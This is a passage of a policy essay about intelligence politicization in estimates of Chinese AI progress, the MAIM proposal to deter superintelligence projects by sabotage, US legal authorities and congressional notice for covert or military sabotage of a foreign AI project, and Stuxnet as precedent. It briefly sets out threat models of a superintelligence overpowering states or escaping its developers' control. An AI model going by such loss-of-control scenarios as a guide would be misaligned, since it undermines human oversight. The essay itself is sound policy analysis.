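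The official in charge of mission integration oversees the NIC and the president's daily brief, and under Directive 203 the ombudsman reports to that official. An analyst who believes that this official has distorted an AI estimate must therefore complain to the official's subordinate. The directive tries to compensate by requiring the ombudsman to operate independently and hold no other job in ODNI. Reporting to Congress or an inspector general would protect the ombudsman better.

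### Four ways to bend an estimate

Politicization, the bending of an assessment to suit what policymakers want, usually takes one of four forms.

- **Direct pressure:** an official tells analysts to change a judgment, or punishes them for it.
- **Selective tasking:** an official asks only the questions whose answers will help, or chooses who gets to answer them.
- **Self-censorship:** analysts soften or omit what they expect their superiors to dislike.
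- **Cherry-picking:** policymakers quote the helpful parts of an honest estimate and ignore the rest.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders are most tempted to politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face strong opposition at home. Secret intelligence can persuade people who distrust a speech. Zulauf adds that analysts also politicize intelligence when they slant their own work to support or oppose a policy.

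In 1976, the president's outside board of intelligence advisers believed that the CIA had been underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The board had a reasonable case, because the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s. George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, agreed to let panels of outsiders, known as Team B, examine the same evidence as the agency's analysts. He presented the exercise as an experiment in competitive analysis.

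But the organizers filled the panel on Soviet intentions, led by the historian Richard Pipes, with people known for a dark view of the subject. This was selective tasking through the choice of authors, and Pipes later defended it as the way to find out whether a gloomier reading was possible. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway, which made its estimate nearly impossible to disprove.

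Direct pressure was milder. The CIA's analysts had to defend their work in person against far more senior opponents, and the final estimate was grimmer than their draft. New evidence may explain part of the change, and some of the analysts may have thought it wiser to concede, though such self-censorship is hard to prove. Somebody then leaked the panel's conclusions, and campaigners for higher military spending quoted them for years. The equivalent for AI might be a review of the evidence for a Chinese breakthrough by people who had already predicted one.

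In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Both judgments were wrong. Zulauf argues that the agencies relied on faulty intelligence, failed to challenge assumptions, and absorbed the prevailing view of the threat. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August that there was no doubt about the weapons, and he visited the CIA several times to question analysts. He and his colleagues said they were asking hard questions, as policymakers should. Two official inquiries found no analyst who said that pressure had changed a judgment.

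That leaves plenty of room for self-censorship, and the presidential commission on the failure concluded that the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. Meanwhile, a Pentagon policy office was combing raw intelligence for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which the department's inspector general later called inappropriate but legal. This is a good example of selective tasking, because the office had little reason to collect evidence against such links.

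The classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes recorded dissent, as it was supposed to. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes cited as proof were for rockets. But the short public version, released a week before Congress voted on the war, omitted much of the hedging and the names of the agencies that disagreed. Reportedly, no more than six senators read past the summary of the classified estimate.

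In early 2025, the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government did not direct the gang Tren de Aragua. The administration was claiming the opposite to justify deporting Venezuelans. Curlee and Feinberg report that Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, to "rethink" the assessment. According to Just Security, the council's revised version in April softened the language but kept the judgment. Asking for a second version is a form of selective tasking when officials do it only with unwelcome answers. Within days of the memo's release in May, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

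Gabbard's office said it fired the two officials because they opposed Trump, but it gave no examples, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*. ODNI officials cited whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda, according to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025). They also said placing the council directly inside ODNI would block politicization. The complaints may have had merit, but none of these explanations identifies an error in the memo.

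The case of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), is less clear. His agency had judged in a preliminary report that American strikes in June 2025 set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump insisted that they had destroyed the sites. Two months after the report, defense officials dismissed Kruse along with two other senior officers, citing only a loss of confidence in him. Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, summarizing an article in The Atlantic, treats his removal as an example of pressure on unwelcome assessments, a connection that is plausible but unproven. The White House had also called the DIA's finding wrong and publicized a more favourable CIA judgment. That may have been cherry-picking, or the CIA may have had better evidence, since the DIA had attached low confidence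 to its early report.

It is harder to tell what other analysts learned from this. A CIA survey found significantly more staff worried about political influence since Trump's return, according to Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*. Al Jazeera reports that most respondents were still satisfied with their immediate managers. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that the dismissals and clearance revocations teach people to keep quiet. The survey doesn't prove that anyone changed what they wrote, and the problem is older than Trump. The Intercept (2024) describes a 2015 survey at the military's Middle East command in which more than 65 per cent said that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis, though the question also counted ordinary editorial disputes.

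In February 2026, Ratcliffe, by then head of the CIA, retracted or ordered revisions to 19 of the agency's reports from the previous decade. CIA (2026) said they fell short of standards of craft and political independence. The successor to the board behind Team B had chosen them from hundreds. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former reviewer of the president's daily brief examines the three that the CIA published, on extremist women, gay rights activists in the Middle East, and contraceptive shortages. He concludes that they contained clear judgments and sourcing and recommended no policy. Outsiders cannot examine the other sixteen, so his point about incentives is stronger than his point about these three. An analyst who writes about Chinese AI now has to consider how a later administration might grade the paper.

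### Pressures particular to AI

Agencies seeking funding have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expects that assessment to push the government to reconsider research cuts and invest in AI and chip manufacturing. The intelligence agencies want money too. In NSPM-11, Trump asked for a plan to build them secure AI computing centres, which Congress would have to fund. During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the Air Force gave the highest counts of Soviet missiles while seeking money for its own.

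The best judges of a Chinese model often work for its American competitors, a conflict of interest that weapons analysts met less often. NSPM-11's partnerships with AI companies are partly meant to prevent "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. A company that reports such copying may be right, but it also gains if officials conclude that China is dangerous and American companies need contracts and light regulation. A chip maker may gain from the claim that China can manage without American chips, because that makes export controls look pointless. Analysts should use evidence from both, and Directive 203 already requires them to describe a source's possible bias. In an AI estimate, that should include naming any contributor that sells to the agency.

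The wish to win a race can distort the estimate in either direction. Trump promised in NSPM-11 to secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", and Government Executive (2026) reports a growing view in the White House that security agencies are adopting AI too slowly. A finding that China is close supports the case for speed, while a finding that it is far behind helps people who want a pause. But an official who has boasted of a huge American lead, or approved chip sales to China, may not want to hear that a Chinese company is close. Jay Clayton, the DNI, argued publicly against a pause before he took charge of the Super Intelligence Force. His analysts know which answer fits his stated position, and he has to approve their estimate. A second team that does not report to him could answer the same question from the same evidence before either team sees the other's estimate.

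## Threatening and authorizing sabotage of a foreign AI project

Suppose the president now believes that the Chinese company is close to a model that can do most of its own AI research. He can threaten to stop the project, disrupt it in secret or attack it openly. Strategists have written mainly about threats. American statutes barely regulate threats but set detailed rules for a president who decides to act.

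### What mutual assured AI malfunction proposes

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance anyway, and they want governments to turn that threat into stable deterrence.

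The argument for threatening sabotage starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons fast enough to overpower everyone else, perhaps even countries with nuclear weapons, and if it lost control of the AI, it might endanger everyone, including its allies. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop such a project whether or not they expect it to succeed, and a government that understands this should hesitate to start one.

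The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear attack brings a nuclear reply. Under MAIM, rivals would disable an AI project before it produced anything to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare such sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and development, each generation building the next. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs working this way. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the original MAIM paper also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as critical capabilities.

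The response would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measure gives the target a chance to back down, and that measure may be enough.

All of this assumes that rivals can see each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because frontier projects need enormous, hot data centres that are hard to bury, and because security at most laboratories is very lax. They want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and eventually to accept inspections. This is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's advice to guard training methods like the blueprints of a bomber. Following his advice would make a government's laboratories harder for a rival to watch, which might make the rival more nervous.

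### The main criticisms and the replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and argue that most of them are missing or doubtful in MAIM. The most important is a clear red line. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI research advances in small steps. If AI systems did half of a company's research in January, 65 per cent in June and 80 per cent in December, with people still approving each new model, a foreign government could not easily say when the company had crossed the line.

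MIRI adds that automated research is a very late place to draw the line, because a company using AI to write ordinary software may be only a short step from using it to build the next AI. It would draw the line earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres, which outsiders can monitor. This would also delay useful AI. MIRI considers the original plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

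Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and other states seem unwilling to test the threshold. Courts also apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable".

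Those vague threats work, but everyone can see a national blackout, so a president who retaliated for one would not have to persuade the public that it had happened. Only an AI company and a few spies can see whether people have stopped supervising the company's research, so a vague line there gives the official who interprets it far more freedom to decide whether it has been crossed.

AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, published a critique of his proposal by Jason Ross Arnold in 2025. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states could misjudge a rival's AI progress by counting its chips and data centres. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack what it took for a bid for dominance, or it might miss a better training method that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company built for much less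 than American frontier models cost, surprised senior officials in two administrations in January 2025. Arnold also points out that a spy needs much the same access to monitor a laboratory as to steal from it, so the victim may not believe that the intruder was only monitoring.

Mistaken estimates could lead to attacks in any race to superintelligence, even if no one adopted MAIM, because frightened governments might attack anyway. But Hendrycks and Khoja want states to develop the means of sabotage and expect norms to become more accepting of it. If governments come to see sabotage as legitimate, mistaken estimates will probably lead to more attacks.

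Another criticism is that the threat may give the target no reason to stop. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged, because the state loses the programme either way. Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 to the rival, the remaining work costs 10, and sabotage would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Carrying on is then worth 30 on average (40 per cent of 100, minus 10), while stopping is worth nothing. The rival should carry on unless it expects doing so to bring further harm worth more than 30.

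Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it does not stop the race. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push a rival towards safer ones, and a rival that spends money protecting its data centres has less for research. If it ignores every warning, others will know what it intends and can "consider sober next steps". Against such a rival, then, the deterrent is whatever comes after the sabotage. MIRI makes the same point as a criticism, because threats of wider punishment are more dangerous than threats to sabotage a single project.

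The attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to weigh that risk before sabotaging an American data centre, and the United States would have to guess at China's equivalent policy.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates that, if America leads, there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China will do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but separating the steps makes it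 easy for readers to see which one they doubt.

Several researchers would rather reduce the motive for an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) starts from the fear that a state with a decisive lead would destroy another's sovereignty. A rival might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent that. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want an AI industry sturdy enough that attacking it would achieve little. Delaney doubts that assurances alone could work, because nobody could hold the winner to them afterwards.

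### Who draws the line and who states it

MAIM's advocates write about what "states" would do. In the United States, the president would decide what counts as intolerable, but his advisers and analysts would have a large influence through how they define it. If the line is "fully automated research", somebody has to decide whether a project still counts as supervised when one engineer approves a thousand experiments a day. The answer could determine whether the country attacks China. An inspector should ask for the written definition and its date, because a change a week before an operation would need explaining.

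MAIM is mutual, so a president who declares automated research intolerable in Hangzhou invites China to say the same about San Francisco. Executive Order 14409 gives him no licensing power to stop American companies from doing the same research. He might persuade them to hold back, or find authority in a statute, but otherwise he would be threatening a foreign company for something American companies remained free to do.

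No statute specifies which official may threaten sabotage. A president can do it in a speech, a secretary of state in a private meeting, and an intelligence chief in a message to a foreign counterpart. The covert action law exempts traditional diplomacy, so a private warning probably requires neither a presidential finding nor notice to Congress. Legislators might not learn that the United States had committed itself to sabotage until the rival ignored the warning.

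Who issues the threat matters because a rival has to believe that it carries the president's authority. As head of the Super Intelligence Force, Clayton could describe a red line, but the force only recommends policy. If he went further than the president intended, China might prepare for an attack that nobody had approved. A public threat also commits the president politically. On Rovner's account of politicization, this gives him a stronger reason to want an intelligence estimate that supports the threat.

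### How a secret power can deter

A government that threatens sabotage has to convince a rival, without revealing its method, that it could disrupt an AI company's project. If it describes the flaw it would exploit in the company's computers, the company will fix the flaw. Nuclear planners had an easier task because everyone knew that missile submarines existed and worked, and only their positions were secret.

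A government threatening sabotage can keep its method secret and still describe the damage it could do. It can also rely on its reputation, and the United States has a considerable one from Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Some methods need no secrecy, since any government with long-range missiles could plainly hit a large building. The least destructive methods are the secret ones, so threats to use them are the hardest to make credible. Threats of open attack are credible, but carrying them out could start a war.

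*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends splitting a national deterrence strategy into a detailed, largely classified document to guide officials and a short public one that deliberately reveals less but still influences adversaries. The recommendation concerns theft of American models and attacks on American AI infrastructure, but the same split would suit a threat of sabotage. The weakness of the split is that the public document could include promises of restraint that are missing from the classified one.

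Covert sabotage also makes a poor warning, because the target may not realize it was attacked. A company whose training run fails may assume its own engineers made a mistake and start again. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, meaning proof of who carried out the attack, because the risk of sabotage makes a project less attractive whoever is responsible. But they also argue that a state can use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which requires the rival to know that it was attacked and why.

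The attacker could solve this by admitting the sabotage privately to the rival's government. The operation could still be covert under American law, because the legal definition depends on whether the government intends its role to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly". Beijing would then know who had damaged the data centre without American voters finding out.

### The finding and who hears about it

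*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. 3093) sets the rules for covert action and exempts activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. An agency therefore does not need a presidential finding to enter a Chinese company's network and learn how advanced its model is, but it does need one to use that access to sabotage the model.

To approve CIA sabotage of a foreign AI project, the president must determine that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He must put this in a written finding that names every agency taking a significant part and states whether outsiders, such as a foreign government or a private company, will take part. The finding cannot authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute, but that restriction does not mention treaties or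 international law.

In an emergency the president can approve a covert action orally, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. With that exception, he cannot approve an operation after it has happened. No agency may spend money on a covert action until a finding exists.

The presidential finding that authorizes a covert action does not have to include the estimate that prompted it. A president could sign a one-sentence finding about preventing a hostile power from gaining a decisive advantage in AI without mentioning that the analysts had written "roughly even chance". But the intelligence committees can request material about a covert action, including its legal basis, and the agencies involved must provide it, subject to "due regard" for protecting exceptionally sensitive matters. A committee should ask for the estimate along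 with the finding.

Normally the president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible after he approves it and before the operation starts, which here means between 1 and 20 March. Under section 3091 of the U.S. Code, he must keep the committees informed of intelligence activities but does not need their approval. They can object in private, ask difficult questions and try to withhold money from later operations.

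The president can limit the report to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight, if he decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests make this essential. The eight are the chair and the senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. He may add other congressional leaders. The report is still due before the operation begins.

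The president must give the eight his written reasons for limiting access. He must also tell the rest of both committees that a finding exists and give them a general description of it, as far as those reasons allow. Depending on how he interprets that limit, they might hear little more than "an operation concerning foreign technology."

Within 180 days the president has to give all members of the committees access to the finding or send the eight a new statement of reasons. If he gave the first statement on 1 March 2027, the deadline is 28 August. A second statement sent that day would extend the restriction to 24 February 2028, and the statute sets no limit on further renewals. Nobody outside the executive branch has to accept the reasons. The rule has some value because it makes the president reconsider, but with two renewals the restriction could easily outlast the commercial life of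 the model he was trying to stop.

The statute also requires a president who gives no prior notice to "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why. The law does not define "timely". In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding that authorised secret missile transfers to Iran, and Congress learned of the dealings only after they became public that November. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that, several months after he signed it, the CIA director and the Senate committee's leaders agreed on advance notice of certain first-time deliveries of military equipment in operations already under way. The senators did not know about the Iran transfers at the time.

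In 1991, Congress wrote into law that findings must be in writing and cannot be retroactive. President George H. W. Bush told legislators that he expected to give any late notice within a few days, but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. A few days could be long enough for a sabotage operation to begin, fail and provoke a response.

After the first report, the president must also report significant changes to the operation. Whether a change is significant depends on factors such as a serious risk to life or a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage. If the March finding covered one training site and officials wanted in May to disrupt a power station that also supplied a town, they should tell the same members again. The DNI and the heads of the agencies involved must also report significant failures, so Clayton has to tell the committees when an operation goes wrong, even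 if his own analysts' estimate helped to justify it.

Whether notice is useful depends partly on its form. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who said earlier notifications were oral, often cursory, and limited to the committees' leaders and one or two senior staff. Since 2010 the law has required written reports, so an inspector at least has a document and a date to look for. The president must also record which members received a finding and when.

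### The military route

The definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities, and Congress later put most secret military hacking in that category through 10 U.S.C. 394, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The president or the secretary of war must authorise such an operation. It can be part of a military plan that either of them approves in anticipation of hostilities or directs, or it can serve to deter or defend against attacks on the United States.

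The law on secret military cyber operations describes secrecy almost as the covert action law does, since both cover operations in which the government intends its role to be hidden and unacknowledged. Yet if the CIA damages a foreign AI company's computers, the president needs a finding and Congress should be told beforehand, while neither may be required if the military does the same damage by the same means.

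The military's authority still has limits. Section 394 covers operations to defend the United States and its allies "when appropriately authorized", and training a model is not an attack. Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage a foreign AI project "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence. Military lawyers would have to decide which view to accept. A legislator should ask for their written opinion, because if sabotaging a foreign project counts as defence, a Chinese attack on an American company probably would too.

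Congress receives notice of some of these operations. Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, as it stood in August 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". The defense committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber, not the intelligence committees. Covert actions are exempt because section 3093 of title 50 covers them.

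An operation can be sensitive only if the armed forces mean it to have a cyber effect on a country with which they are not in acknowledged hostilities. In addition, either officials must rate a risk such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection as medium or high, or the secretary must choose to treat the operation as sensitive. Officials would find it hard to rate an attack on a leading Chinese AI company as a low risk for retaliation. But the department does the rating, so an inspector should look at the assessment as well as the notice. The secretary must still include operations rated low in a quarterly briefing to the same committees.

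The 48-hour rule may not cover preparation. To disrupt a network quickly, the military may need to gain access months earlier and wait. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change the oversight of some such preparatory operations. Congress has since rewritten the definition of covered operations, but it still refers to operations intended to achieve a cyber effect, and lawyers could argue that gaining access has no effect yet. The committees might therefore read a notice a year after the most important decision.

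The military route also concentrates authority. Since 2010 the NSA director has also commanded Cyber Command, which carries out military operations online. Under the executive order the same officer sets the hacking threshold for American models, and he could carry out an attack on a foreign one.

### One disruption by four routes

Suppose the president wants to delay the company's training site for three months, and officials offer him four ways to do it on 20 March 2027. The CIA could act under the finding, with the notice described above. Cyber Command could act on an order from the president or the secretary of war, and the defense committees would hear about it by 22 March.

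The third possibility is that an ally carries out the sabotage. If the ally acts on behalf of the United States, or the CIA supplies money or a significant part of the work, the operation is still a covert action. The finding then has to state that an outside party will take part, though the provision does not expressly require naming it. If the ally decides for itself and Americans only share what they know about the site, the president might not need a finding. The difference could depend on what was said in one conversation. Telling the ally that the United States is worried about a building is intelligence sharing, but saying it would be grateful if the building stopped working in March starts to look like a request.

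An ally carrying out the sabotage would follow its own rules for authorising it. In Britain, for instance, a minister would normally authorise the operation under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, and Congress would have no right to see the authorisation. An inspector in Washington could still ask what American agencies gave the ally, when, and what they expected it to do.

Finally, the president could order an open strike. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, he must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities and report to its leaders within 48 hours of doing so. Forces must normally withdraw after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. Presidents of both parties have claimed the power to order limited strikes without a vote in Congress. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* also provides for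 notice to the defense committees within 48 hours, but it mainly covers operations to kill or capture people, so it might not apply to a missile aimed at an empty building.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the question of whether AI companies and their scientists are lawful targets in wartime if the military relies on their work. An open strike would make this question urgent, and the lawyers assessing it would also have to consider the staff working at night.

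| Route | Who approves | Who in Congress must hear | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA covert action, ordinary notice | President, in a written finding | All members of both intelligence committees | Before it starts |
| CIA covert action, limited notice | President, in a written finding | Gang of Eight; other committee members get a general description | Before it starts, with new reasons or full access within 180 days |
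| CIA covert action, late notice | President, in a written finding | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" afterwards |
| Military cyber operation | President or secretary of war | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterwards if "sensitive", otherwise at a quarterly briefing |
| Ally acting for the United States | President, in a written finding, and the ally's government | As for a CIA covert action | As for a CIA covert action |
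| Ally acting on its own | The ally's government | Probably nobody about the operation itself | No set time |
| Open military force | President | Leaders of both chambers | Consultation beforehand where possible, and a report within 48 hours |

Each route could have the same effect on the target, but the choice of route determines whether anyone in Congress can object before the operation happens. A president who expects objections has a reason to prefer the military or an ally. He also has reasons to choose the CIA, because congressional leaders who heard about an operation in advance find it harder to disown later, and China might treat a military attack as an act of war. Officials will usually have compared several routes, so a reviewer should ask for the memo that recommended one and check whether it mentions notification as an advantage.

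### Disputes over notice in 2025 and 2026

The recent public disputes concern Iran, Venezuela and boats in the Caribbean, not AI. Republican leaders in Congress knew beforehand that American bombers would strike Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, complained that they had not known. The White House replied that it had made courtesy calls to leaders of both parties.

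If the strikes had been a covert action, telling only the president's own party would have broken the law, because the Gang of Eight includes four members of the minority when one party controls both chambers. Giving those eight advance notice of open bombing is mostly a custom. The strikes are the nearest recent parallel to an open attack on an AI site, since the United States was trying to set back a rival's strategic technology based on disputed intelligence.

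In October 2025 Trump publicly confirmed that he had authorised covert CIA action in Venezuela. His statement did not reveal when the committees had received a finding or how much it covered. A member who thought the finding was late or incomplete could not have explained why without disclosing classified information. Later that month, officials briefed only Republican senators on the legal basis for military strikes on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, and Warner protested again.

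American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, acknowledged that the administration had not told Congress in advance, and argued that prior notice would have ruined this kind of mission. Trump added that Congress tends to leak. Surprise mattered to the soldiers' safety, but the planner of any secret operation could make the same argument, and the covert action law already addresses it by letting the president limit notice to eight members of Congress.

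This argument would be weaker for a sabotage operation. Soldiers on a raid are in danger for hours, so the government can notify the committees a day later without adding to the risk. Sabotage of a training site might go on for months, and if "afterwards" means after the last disruption, the committees might not learn until summer about an operation that began in March.

### No confirmed case so far

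No government has publicly admitted sabotaging a rival's AI project, and no case has been publicly proved. In April 2025, MIRI asked why states were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to hold back rivals' AI. Perhaps governments did not yet believe that a rival was close enough, or they feared the response, or they thought sabotage would cause only a short delay. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides continued, but more slowly.

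Sabotage may also have happened and stayed secret. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so an attack could go unnoticed, and a company that suspected one might not want its investors to know. Legislators can use the notification laws to reduce this uncertainty. A member of an intelligence committee can ask whether any finding covers a foreign AI project, and a member of a defense committee can ask whether any notice under section 395 has concerned one. Both would need to ask, because a "no" to one committee would not rule out a "yes" to the other.

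## Stuxnet as a precedent for covert sabotage

The best-documented case of states secretly sabotaging a rival's strategic technology is the Stuxnet malware attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, tubes that spin fast enough to separate lighter uranium from heavier. Lightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and more highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb.

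The US government has never officially acknowledged the attack, so accounts of who ordered it rely mostly on journalists' unnamed sources. The evidence about the damage is better, because International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were regularly counting the centrifuges.

### What two presidents decided

In August 2005 Iran reached an impasse in talks with European governments and announced that it would start enriching uranium at Natanz. Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks urged George W. Bush to consider a military strike, according to SecurityWeek's summary of a 2012 account by David Sanger of The New York Times. Bush instead began a programme code-named "Olympic Games", reportedly together with Israel.

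Some of the preparation for Stuxnet came before Bush approved it. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) that in November 2005 the developers registered internet domains for controlling the malware. Early in 2006 they ran a sabotage test in the United States and showed Bush the results, and he authorised the operation once he understood that it could work. A Dutch agent installed the code in Iran in the autumn of 2007. Zetter describes the aim as slow, puzzling damage that would delay enrichment and allow time to get Iran back into negotiations.

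Barack Obama inherited the programme. PRI's *Obama ordered cyberattacks on Iran, says New York Times* (2012) reports that he ordered an increase in the attacks during his first months in office. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) quotes the Washington Post's own sources, who also said the attack went ahead under his secret orders.

Obama had to decide again whether to continue in the summer of 2010, when the code got out of Natanz and onto the internet. By Sanger's account, he discussed it with Vice President Joe Biden and CIA director Leon Panetta, then carried on. Popular Science's *Obama Ordered Stuxnet Virus, Part of Organized Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) says that two new versions hit the plant in the following weeks. The three men were judging whether their own operation had failed, and no outsider is known to have taken part in the decision.

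### How the code hid the damage

The Natanz control systems were not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the code in, probably on a removable drive. Once there, it took over the industrial controllers and sent false readings to the operators.

An early version of Stuxnet, active by late 2007, secretly closed valves on some of the centrifuges. It attacked only six of the eighteen cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) in one section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) calls the reason for this limit unclear, but suggests that it could have let the attack damage many machines without making the operators suspicious.

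A later version of Stuxnet sped the centrifuges up for fifteen minutes, close to the point at which the rotors would fly apart. It then let them run normally for about 27 days before slowing them sharply for fifty minutes. Iran's centrifuges already broke often, so an engineer who found a few more broken ones than usual would probably have blamed bad parts or assembly, and might have spent months looking for the fault.

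### Counting the damage

The usual figure of 1,000 destroyed centrifuges comes from inspectors' data. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from the IAEA's quarterly reports that Iran had removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. The number installed at the plant peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to ten per cent could fail in a normal year, which would be roughly 220 a quarter, so losing 1,000 in about three months was four or five times the normal rate.

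Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the kinds of motor-control equipment that Stuxnet looked for. They considered whether Iran had built one section badly, but that would not explain why its centrifuges ran for so long before failing together. They also reported that Iran's output of enriched uranium rose in the same three months and stayed at the higher level afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with claims that the sabotage succeeded. Output was still far below what the machines were designed to produce.

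The dates don't fit Sanger's account either. He reported that nearly 1,000 centrifuges went down temporarily in the weeks after the code escaped in the summer of 2010, but the inspectors' figures put the big loss at least five months earlier. There may have been two episodes, or his sources may have combined separate events.

Estimates of the delay are weaker still. Sanger cited internal Obama administration estimates of eighteen months to two years, and Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* (2024) repeats a figure of "several years" from the Dutch press. Idle centrifuges alone can't account for either. In February 2010 about 3,800 centrifuges were enriching uranium, and in August six cascades in the damaged section, or about 1,000 machines, were still idle. If those 1,000 would otherwise have worked for seven months, Iran lost less than two months of the plant's output at the February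 rate. A delay of eighteen months would have to come mostly from other effects, such as damage before 2009, caution about installing more machines, or time engineers spent looking for faults that didn't exist. Any of these could have been large, but inspectors' centrifuge counts wouldn't show them clearly.

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and argued that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance, perhaps by teaching its engineers to protect their systems before they had built a much larger plant. Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that such weapons are so complicated to build and aim that they add only a little to the power of states that are already strong.

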